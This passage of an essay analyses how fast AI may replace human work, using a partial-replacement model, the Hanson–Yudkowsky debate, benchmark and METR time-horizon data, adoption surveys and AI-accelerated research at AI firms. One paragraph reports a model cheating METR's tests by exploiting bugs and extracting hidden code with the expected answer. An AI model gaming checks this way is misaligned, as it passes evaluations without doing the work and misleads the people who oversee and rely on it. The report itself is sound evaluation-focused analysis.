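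The speed of replacement also depends on whether employers lay people off. If careers last 40 years and staff are evenly spread in age, a company that replaces only workers who retire would take 32 years to go from 10 to 90 percent machines, almost exactly as long as the tractor took. A company willing to lay people off can move much faster, as AT&T did within each city.

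## When an older technology keeps part of the work

Tractors and automatic telephone exchanges eventually took nearly all the work of farm horses and operators, but some old technologies keep a large share of theirs. Hanson tries to explain the difference in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a 2019 blog post that also appears in the collection *Our Future*. Gravel may still cover a lot of road, he says, but asphalt carries most of the traffic. Cars haven't replaced walking to the same extent, and builders still use a great deal of wood even though steel has replaced it in many structures.

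Hanson's explanation compares how much better the new technology is on average with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Asphalt is better than gravel on almost any busy road, and the reasons are much the same from road to road. A car is far better than walking for a ten-mile trip but useless for getting from one room to another. As an extreme case, Hanson imagines a contest between all the technologies whose names start with A and all those whose names start with G. Each group is so varied that neither is likely to replace the other.

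Whether an older technology counts as surviving depends on how broadly one defines it. Travel without an engine has survived the car, but the horse-drawn cab is nearly extinct. "Human minds" is a very broad category, so it is more likely to survive, but a single occupation may be as narrow a category as the cab.

### A model of partial replacement

A simple model, which is not Hanson's and uses invented numbers, illustrates how the average and the variation work together.

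Define the new technology's advantage on a task as the value of the work it does per dollar, divided by the same figure for the old technology. An advantage of 2 makes it twice as good a deal. If buyers always choose the better deal, the new technology wins every task where its advantage is above 1, which is where the natural logarithm of the advantage is above 0. Suppose that across tasks these logarithms follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean *m* and spread *s*. The new technology's share of the work is then

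*f* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*m*/*s*</sup>).

When *m* is zero, the two technologies split the work evenly. When *m* is three times *s*, the old one keeps about 5 percent. If the spread *s* is 0.1, as it might be for road surfaces, the new technology has to be 1.35 times as good a deal on a typical task to reduce the old one to that share. If *s* is 1, it has to be about 20 times as good.

If *m* grows by *g* each year, the logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*), which equals *m*/*s*, rises by *g*/*s* a year. This gives the Fisher–Pry curve with *k* = *g*/*s*, and *f* takes 4.39*s*/*g* years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

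| Spread across tasks | *g* = 0.1 (advantage grows 11% a year) | *g* = 0.4 (49% a year) | *g* = 1 (172% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 | 22 years | 5.5 years | 2.2 years |
| *s* = 1 | 44 years | 11 years | 4.4 years |
| *s* = 2 | 88 years | 22 years | 8.8 years |

A historical curve shows only the ratio of *g*, the rate of improvement, to *s*, the spread in conditions. The tractor's 33-year takeover could mean slow improvement on fairly similar farms or fast improvement on very different ones, so we can't work out the spread from a past takeover and apply it to AI.

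Results for the last few percent of the work depend heavily on assuming a logistic distribution, in which the old technology's share keeps shrinking towards zero. If customers insist on a person for some of the work, as chess spectators do, people will keep doing that part however large *m* becomes.

### Why people may lose faster than emulations

In 2019 Hanson estimated that human brains earn more than half of world income, far more than the cost of all computer hardware and software. In his account, two opposing forces determine how quickly computers take over the rest of the work.

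The variety of mental work slows the takeover. Mental work includes comforting a patient, pricing insurance and designing a bridge, and a machine's advantage is unlikely to be similar in all three. This variation makes *s* large in the model.

Hanson also counts the variety of computer systems as a reason for human minds to survive, but this is doubtful because a buyer needs only the best system for each task. If each of ten kinds of software has a 20 percent chance of beating a person at a given task, and their strengths are unrelated, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will beat the person. Real systems often fail at the same tasks, so having ten would help less, but the variety still favours the machines. Variety among people helps people in the same way, since an employer can look for someone with the right talent.

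The takeover speeds up because chips improve. Better chips help with every kind of work at once, so they raise *g* without raising *s*, which is why Hanson thinks living people could lose most mental work quickly.

An emulation would run on the same chips as a purpose-built mind, so cheaper hardware would help both equally. Suppose *s* is 1, cheaper hardware adds 0.3 a year to purpose-built minds' advantage over living people, and better software adds 0.1. Purpose-built minds would then go from doing 10 percent of the work to 90 percent in 11 years if they competed with living people, but in 44 years if they competed with emulations.

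Cheaper hardware matters less where machines do the work badly. If an AI system misreads one contract in ten, halving its price won't persuade a law firm to switch to it. Developers can use cheaper chips to train a larger model that makes fewer mistakes, but with diminishing returns. On tasks like this, living people would have some of the protection that Hanson expects emulations to have.

The same arithmetic illustrates Hanson's prediction that emulations would win back work from other software. Suppose *s* is 1 and *m* is 2 for software against living people, so software does 88 percent of the work. If emulations then become available at a tenth of the price of people, *m* falls by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and software's share drops to 43 percent. Living people would get very little of the rest, because emulations could do nearly all the same mental work for much less.

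This reasoning made Hanson far more confident about *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on an economy of emulations. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 5 percent of possible futures. In 2019 he put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80 percent. He offered to bet at even odds that emulations would earn more than X percent of world income within D doublings of the economy after becoming as cheap as a typical worker. He didn't give values for X or D, and the bet's time period would never begin if emulations never became that cheap.

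### Linked tasks, standards and new work

The model compares humans and machines on each task separately, but most jobs combine tasks that are hard to split up. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks, and the employer gives all of them to whichever is better on average, the human or the machine. If the machine's strengths on the ten tasks are unrelated, its strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out, so its advantage varies less across jobs than across tasks. With *s* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, the takeover would start later but take about 15 years instead of 44. But if failing at one task ruins the whole job, a machine that is good enough at 90 percent of tasks can do only about 35 percent of jobs.

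*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) discusses how far AI systems' work will be divided up. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, expected many narrow services such as translation, often from separate firms. Developing new services would itself be one of these services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system trained on a whole task usually beats one assembled from separately designed parts. Another critic added that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly.

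Hanson compared this with the old prediction, which he traced to Marx and Engels, that each industry would end up with one giant firm. In practice, companies do the work that needs close coordination with their main business and buy the rest. He thought people were making the same mistake about AI by imagining one huge system with little internal structure. So far, language models have mostly supported Shah's view, since one model can translate, summarise and write programs, which used to take separate products. But these models also use search engines and other software, so some division of labour remains.

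Entrenched standards would delay a takeover without necessarily making it more gradual. If switching is so inconvenient that firms wait until machines offer twice the value for money that people do, the whole curve shifts about 7 years later at *g* = 0.1, but only about 8 months later at *g* = 1. Once most firms have switched, their standards suit the machines, and the inconvenience falls on the firms that still rely on people.

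The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but new kinds of work can start out with either people or machines. People did the typing at first, but a general-purpose machine might take up a new task as soon as it exists.

### Whether one insight could sweep the field

None of the takeovers in the table requires a sudden breakthrough. For machines to go from 10 to 90 percent in one step with *s* = 1, their typical advantage would have to jump 81-fold. Hanson thinks that would take an insight far larger than anything research has produced in a long time. He calls it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to "invent" AGI this way, though he doesn't call it impossible.

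In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance of a more extreme event, in which a single AI goes without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10 percent.

Hanson's main evidence was the history of other innovations. He thought useful insights follow something like a power law, with many that help in narrow cases and a few that help almost everywhere. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never seemed to make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools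 also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky didn't think this was a fair test, because Engelbart's tools didn't change their users' brains. He also argued that one insight can make many problems easier to solve. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them reproduce. Someone who understands addition needs none of those special cases, and Yudkowsky expected a better mental architecture to replace many separate tricks in the same way.

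Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Hanson compared intelligence to what makes New York a great city, which is spread over thousands of little things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, which has a design and a function. He pointed out that the same experimental method had worked in chemistry and biology. Hanson answered that science had needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change in their brains.

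Even a large insight gives a team a lasting lead only if its rivals can't get it. Hanson said that if each of two teams has thirty insights the other lacks, neither is far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency keeps its secrets. He also cited an analysis by Shulman in which a seller whose emulations ran 10 percent faster would soon control the whole market. But Yudkowsky conceded that real markets are too inefficient for this to happen. He recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less efficient ones still took ten years to go out of business.

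When AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games in 2017, Yudkowsky counted it as strong evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are, although two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed testing whether AI research is unusually lumpy by checking whether a few papers collect an unusually large share of its citations. A 2018 review in *Science* had found that the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field.

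The test is weak because researchers might cite the best paper in their field equally often whether it was a slight improvement or a revolution. Hanson mentioned this possibility but thought it unlikely.

Many small steps can also produce a sudden result. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of the first atomic bomb. It took many improvements, none of which produced an explosion by itself, to make a bomb that released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT. Some AI researchers expect something similar to happen with jobs. If nearly all jobs depend on the same few abilities, such as learning from what other people know, a machine that gradually reached human level in those abilities would overtake people at many jobs at about the same time. In the model, that means a small *s*.

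### How the forecasts from the debate have done

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, compares forecasts from 2008 to 2013 with later events and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Readers disputed several of the verdicts, and the evidence since then supports a more even score.

| Subject | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the database of hand-entered facts | Promising | Nearly worthless | Yudkowsky |
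| First route to machine intelligence | Emulation, by a modest margin | Designed AI | Yudkowsky |
| Design of AI systems | Will converge, so improvements spread | Too varied for improvements to spread | Hanson |
| Computing power | A main source of ability | Much less important than algorithms | Hanson |
| Source of broad ability | A vast stock of content | A good architecture | Both |
| Who pulls ahead | Many competitors advance together | One project could leave the rest behind | Hanson |

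Yudkowsky's best forecast was about breadth. He said a machine couldn't match people at biology research unless its mind could also learn many other jobs, just as a real economy can't produce toasters without being able to produce dishwashers. Language models have the breadth he expected, but they got it by training on an enormous amount of human writing, the content Hanson thought important. Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that general architectures would carry over to many tasks, as GPT-3's did, but the 2023 essay reports that a search of the debate found no clear statement of this.

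The transformer is the nearest thing to the large architectural insight Yudkowsky had in mind. The same basic design now handles text, images, speech and code. But Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, before Google had a comparable product on the market.

Later ideas spread quickly even when firms tried to keep them secret. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly to the full version of o1.

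Progress has also been very expensive. Stanford's *AI Index* put the computing cost of training the original transformer at about $900 and that of GPT-4, from 2023, at about $78 million. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. His guess was about running a mind, and finding one by training takes far more computation, but a reader could not have inferred from it that AI companies would need giant data centres.

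A reader of the essay estimated how much computing power and algorithms each contributed to progress. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computation needed for one standard image-recognition result by a factor of 44, while the computation in a single large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Another reader objected that the 44-fold gain applied to one narrow measure and overstated general progress.

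Ideas and chips can both be essential. One reader guessed that people in 2008 with the recipe for a small GPT model could have built one in about a year, while people with modern chips and no recipe would have needed many years. This is speculation, but it is a fair reason not to conclude from heavy spending on chips that the ideas mattered little.

The table simplifies the verdict on sharing. Yudkowsky expected that even two AIs with the same design would think in effectively different languages. He was partly right, but even unrelated models can share skills through ordinary text. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples and finetuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, slightly better than R1-Zero.

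Hanson's forecasts of timing look worse. In 2008 he expected emulations in two to six decades, which meant 2028 at the earliest, and nobody has emulated a human brain so far. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Nobody can settle that forecast yet, but progress in language models since then makes such a long wait much less likely.

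Yudkowsky's forecast that one AI would improve itself within weeks until it far surpassed everything else hasn't come true either. But the forecast was about machines that can redesign themselves without help, so the success of language models built by large teams doesn't refute it.

Premise 4 depends more on whether one design works for many tasks than on whether several firms have it. An improvement to such a design can raise the machines' advantage in translation, accounting and programming together, which means a higher *g* in the model. An employer can buy the improved system whether one firm sells it or five do, and competition among the five will probably make it cheaper. So even if Hanson is right that no single team will dominate, he could be wrong to expect that this will leave plenty of work for human minds.

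## How quickly AI has overtaken people so far

Premise 4 can now be supported with evidence from AI itself, rather than from earlier technologies such as tractors and telephone exchanges. AI systems have recently gone from failing a hard test to near-perfect scores in little more than a year. They have been slower to become reliable at long, messy tasks, and slower still to take over people's jobs.

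### From beginner to champion

The first complete chess program dates from around 1957 and played about as well as a human beginner. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from that level to surpassing the best human players, because a program called Rybka passed the highest human rating in 2006. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a player can win a match against someone with a higher rating, so that win alone doesn't show that AI had surpassed the best humans.

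In chess's Elo system, a player with a 400-point rating lead is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent. A beginner is rated about 800. Programs took 49 years to rise from that level to 2,902, Rybka's rating in 2006, when Kasparov's was 2,851. They gained about 43 points a year on average, enough for a program to score 56 percent against the previous year's version. At that pace, it takes about 31 years to get from an average player's 1,500 to Kasparov's level, but only 15 from a typical professional's 2,200. Programs were therefore no threat to professionals for a long part of the 49 years.

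The early data are poor. AI Impacts couldn't trace the source of the 1957 rating, and another chart shows a program rated above 1,000 by about 1950. Also, Rybka's rating comes from a Swedish list of chess computers, while Kasparov's comes from human tournaments.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives 21 years for StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and programs get five guesses at each label.

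| Task | Reached beginner level | Passed the human benchmark | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Around 1998 | Around 2019 (high professional level) | 21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI took three years to go from beginner to expert human level on ImageNet, partly because people practise the task so little. The beginners were five people, some of the researchers and a few of their friends, and their median accuracy was 81 percent. The expert was the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures, and had an error rate of 5.1 percent. A network reached 4.5 percent in 2015. Nobody has practised ImageNet since childhood, as chess champions have practised chess, so the best possible human score may be better than the expert's.

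In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, Karlsson doubts that machines had overtaken people. Many of the labels depend on fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog. People who get the breed wrong still recognize a dog, while a network may mistake it for a rug. A later study accepted several correct labels per picture and separated living things from objects. It found a median human accuracy of 99 percent, compared with 95 percent for the best model.

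### Benchmarks since 2025

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

Epoch had meanwhile published a corrected version of the test in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 percent would have meant solving only about 9 percent of the rest.

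These 14 months aren't comparable with the 49 years in chess, because Tier 4 covers only the top of the human range. Most people would score zero on it, so a model that scores 5 percent is already far above a human beginner.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 started much lower. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, and the people its designers tested could solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent in March 2026 and a score of 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's neutral *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that uses special features from OpenAI. With the second harness, it needed 51.7 percent fewer actions per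 level than people did on average.

The neutral harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. But an employer would use whatever harness works best, so the higher score better indicates how well a model could do on such puzzles in practice. Few jobs resemble these games, which are closed worlds where the same action always has the same effect. The foundation doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

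Designers also build new tests from problems that current models can't solve. A first score near zero therefore doesn't mean that AI had been stuck on such problems for long, and a steep rise afterwards is partly due to when measurement began.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR measures something closer to work. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a logistic curve, which one can write as

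*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run. When agents get a task right, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

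*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI can complete half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and has since doubled closer to every four. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

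AI has since progressed beyond the tasks used to measure it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five.

Those two figures imply a doubling time of two months, but this estimate is very uncertain because METR has few very long tasks and, for many of them, only an estimate of how long a person would take. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

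Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts. The cheating is also a bad sign for employers, since a model that passes checks without doing the work needs more supervision.

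The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The true doubling time would be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner, but this possible bias remains untested.

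METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and an automatic check, and the people METR timed had no more background than a new employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's newer tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

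### Reliability inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of everyday two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers' agents complete alone rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. These are the company's own estimates, and nobody outside has checked them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of data to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of 4 hours.

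The logistic curve helps to show what is going on. Fitting it to OpenAI's four percentages, with each range of times represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these rough values:

| Month (2026) | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50 percent horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but still failed many short ones. The 80 percent result is weaker because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any covered by the four percentages.

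Researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and they probably choose harder ones as the agents improve. This would hide some of the progress in Naam's comparison, and he can't fully correct for it. Part of the gap with METR also comes from measuring tasks against different people. An expert who knows the project may finish in 20 minutes what takes a hired programmer three hours, so the same task counts as much shorter at OpenAI.

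An 80 percent success rate is low for most jobs. Whether a partly reliable agent is useful depends on how quickly someone can tell a good result from a bad one. A faulty program often crashes at once, but a plausible error in a contract may go unnoticed until there is a lawsuit.

### Work that people would pay for

GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison of AI work with an expert's, covers a wider range of occupations. Its 1,320 tasks come from nine industries and include preparing a legal brief and a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI reports that the share of AI work at least as good as the expert's rose from 47.6 percent at the launch in September 2025 to 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

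At face value, AI went from slightly worse than experienced professionals to clearly better in six months. But OpenAI scored its own models in the later tests, and the professionals judging the work agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. Asking a client what they want also earns no credit on the test. And the score counts only how often the AI loses, so a slightly dull slide counts as much as a dangerous drug dose.

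AI has done much worse on the Remote Labor Index. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including animations, floor plans and video games. Half of them had taken a person more than 11 hours. The researchers gave AI agents the same briefs and files, then had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later managed 3.75 percent.

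Both agents are now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. They are more useful for comparison with GDPval, because models from the same few months scored near 50 percent on GDPval and under 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The freelance projects in the index are longer and often involve video or three-dimensional design. The models of the time were bad at checking such work, and many of their files were corrupt or incomplete. The index also leaves out work that needs regular contact with the client. Neither test can be used to predict how many accountants an accounting firm will need.

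### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. (Older Census figures of around 10 percent come from a narrower question, so joining the two series would exaggerate the growth.)

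The Fisher–Pry equation gives a rough forecast from these figures. The logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*) rose by 0.25 in eight months, or 0.38 a year. At that pace, half of firms would use AI in a little over three years, and the takeover time from 10 to 90 percent would be about 12 years, almost three times as fast as the tractor. But a forecast based on two points is unreliable, as the tractor figures showed.

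Large firms are ahead in adopting AI agents. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate AI's effect on profit.

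A company counts as a user in these surveys if one employee has a chatbot rewrite emails, so the surveys are weak evidence of displacement. AI could also be widely used and raise output only slightly. In 2025, Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Their code remained about 40 percent more complex. This fits Hanson's expectation that machine-written code rots faster, although these were early tools and newer agents can do some of the cleanup.

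### Young workers

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study the records of ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. In August 2026, they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, was 19 percent below that of their peers. They had estimated the gap at 13 percent in the first version of their study, a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement among workers overall.

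A gap of 19 percent doesn't mean a fifth of these workers were dismissed. In 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger looked at 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting AI had cut junior employment mostly by hiring fewer people. This change is easy to overlook because firms don't announce their decisions not to hire.

Several other causes are possible. Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. A change in US tax law also made it more expensive to employ programmers from 2022 until Congress largely reversed it in 2025. Jobs that AI can do from text may also be the easiest to move abroad.

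Brynjolfsson and his colleagues address some of this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a rise in interest rates should affect a firm's older and younger staff in similar ways. The gap remained when they left out technology companies, and it kept growing after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. These checks make AI a likely contributor, but a firm that is short of money for any reason may still stop hiring juniors first.

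In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on workers' pay or hours. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out an average effect larger than about 1 percent. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were in common use, and an average over all ages could hide losses among the youngest workers.

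### Why use lags behind ability

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known explanation of the lag. It distinguishes three stages: progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and changes in how people and organisations work. Each stage has its own pace, so a breakthrough in methods can take decades to affect how people work. The paper draws on the history of factory electrification, where the large gains came after owners had reorganised the work.

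"AI as Normal Technology" argues that progress will be slowest in work where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a program from the health software company Epic that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a study in real hospitals. Hospitals can only discover such failures by introducing a system slowly and monitoring the results.

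Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring change by the number of users. In an August 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

The best reply is that AI, unlike the electric motor, can do part of the work of its own adoption. A coding agent can write the program that connects a company's old customer database to a new system, test it, and draft the instructions for staff. If adoption is slow mainly because too few people can do this work, each better model shortens the time needed to adopt the next one.

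OpenAI is an extreme example of a workplace with few obstacles to using AI. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the work done by OpenAI's agents rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day. But those researchers are experts in AI, have almost unlimited access to it and can check its work themselves. A hospital has none of these advantages, and an agent can't shorten a clinical trial or decide who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. The reply is strongest for ordinary office software, which also accounts for a large part of the exposed employment.

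Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be hard to defend if profits and output began to rise as steeply as benchmark scores. They would have predicted McKinsey's flat 37 percent, but that figure is also consistent with the opposing view, since a company that has just bought AI agents would not expect to profit from them in the first year.

### AI research done by AI

All these speeds could increase if AI takes over more of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI's contribution is growing rapidly, based on their own measurements. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

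AI agents are better at some parts of AI development than others. According to OpenAI, they succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at monitoring a training run, 35 percent at launching one and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's specialists said that the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people. One thought he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure how long this would last.

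The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of 11 weeks with access to the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its central finding, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure was the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

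In informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, all the work gets done about twice as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 2.2 times, unless it could also do some of the remaining 45 percent.

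There are good reasons to doubt that AI research has doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a speedup of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Naam points out that the company was also catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. OpenAI puts progress at the frontier at 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent above Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024.

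The index also favours tasks with answers that a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best. If research now depends more on judgement, the scores could rise twice as fast without science advancing twice as fast. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal, saying that the details could help others speed up too. He agreed that AI was accelerating the research but found it hard to say by how much.

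The estimates have nonetheless been rising. METR (2026) had already examined in September whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, but its own tests were limited to ten working days and five kinds of task. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that model's system card, the technical report Anthropic published with it, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher still because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

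Companies and governments can also slow AI down on purpose, as OpenAI did when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

If the doubling is real and lasts, scores on tests with checkable answers should rise sooner than past trends suggest. The effect on long, untidy work is less certain. AI did worst at judgement in METR's newer tests, OpenAI's researchers also find it weakest there, and faster progress in mathematics may not improve its judgement. In the model of partial replacement, doubling the yearly growth in the machines' advantage halves the takeover time, for example from 11 years to 5.5. That is an upper limit on the effect on displacement, because it assumes employers switch as soon as the machine is the better deal. In the summer of 2026, most American firms had not begun using AI, although models could already do many of their office tasks.

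## What being outcompeted would mean for wages and control

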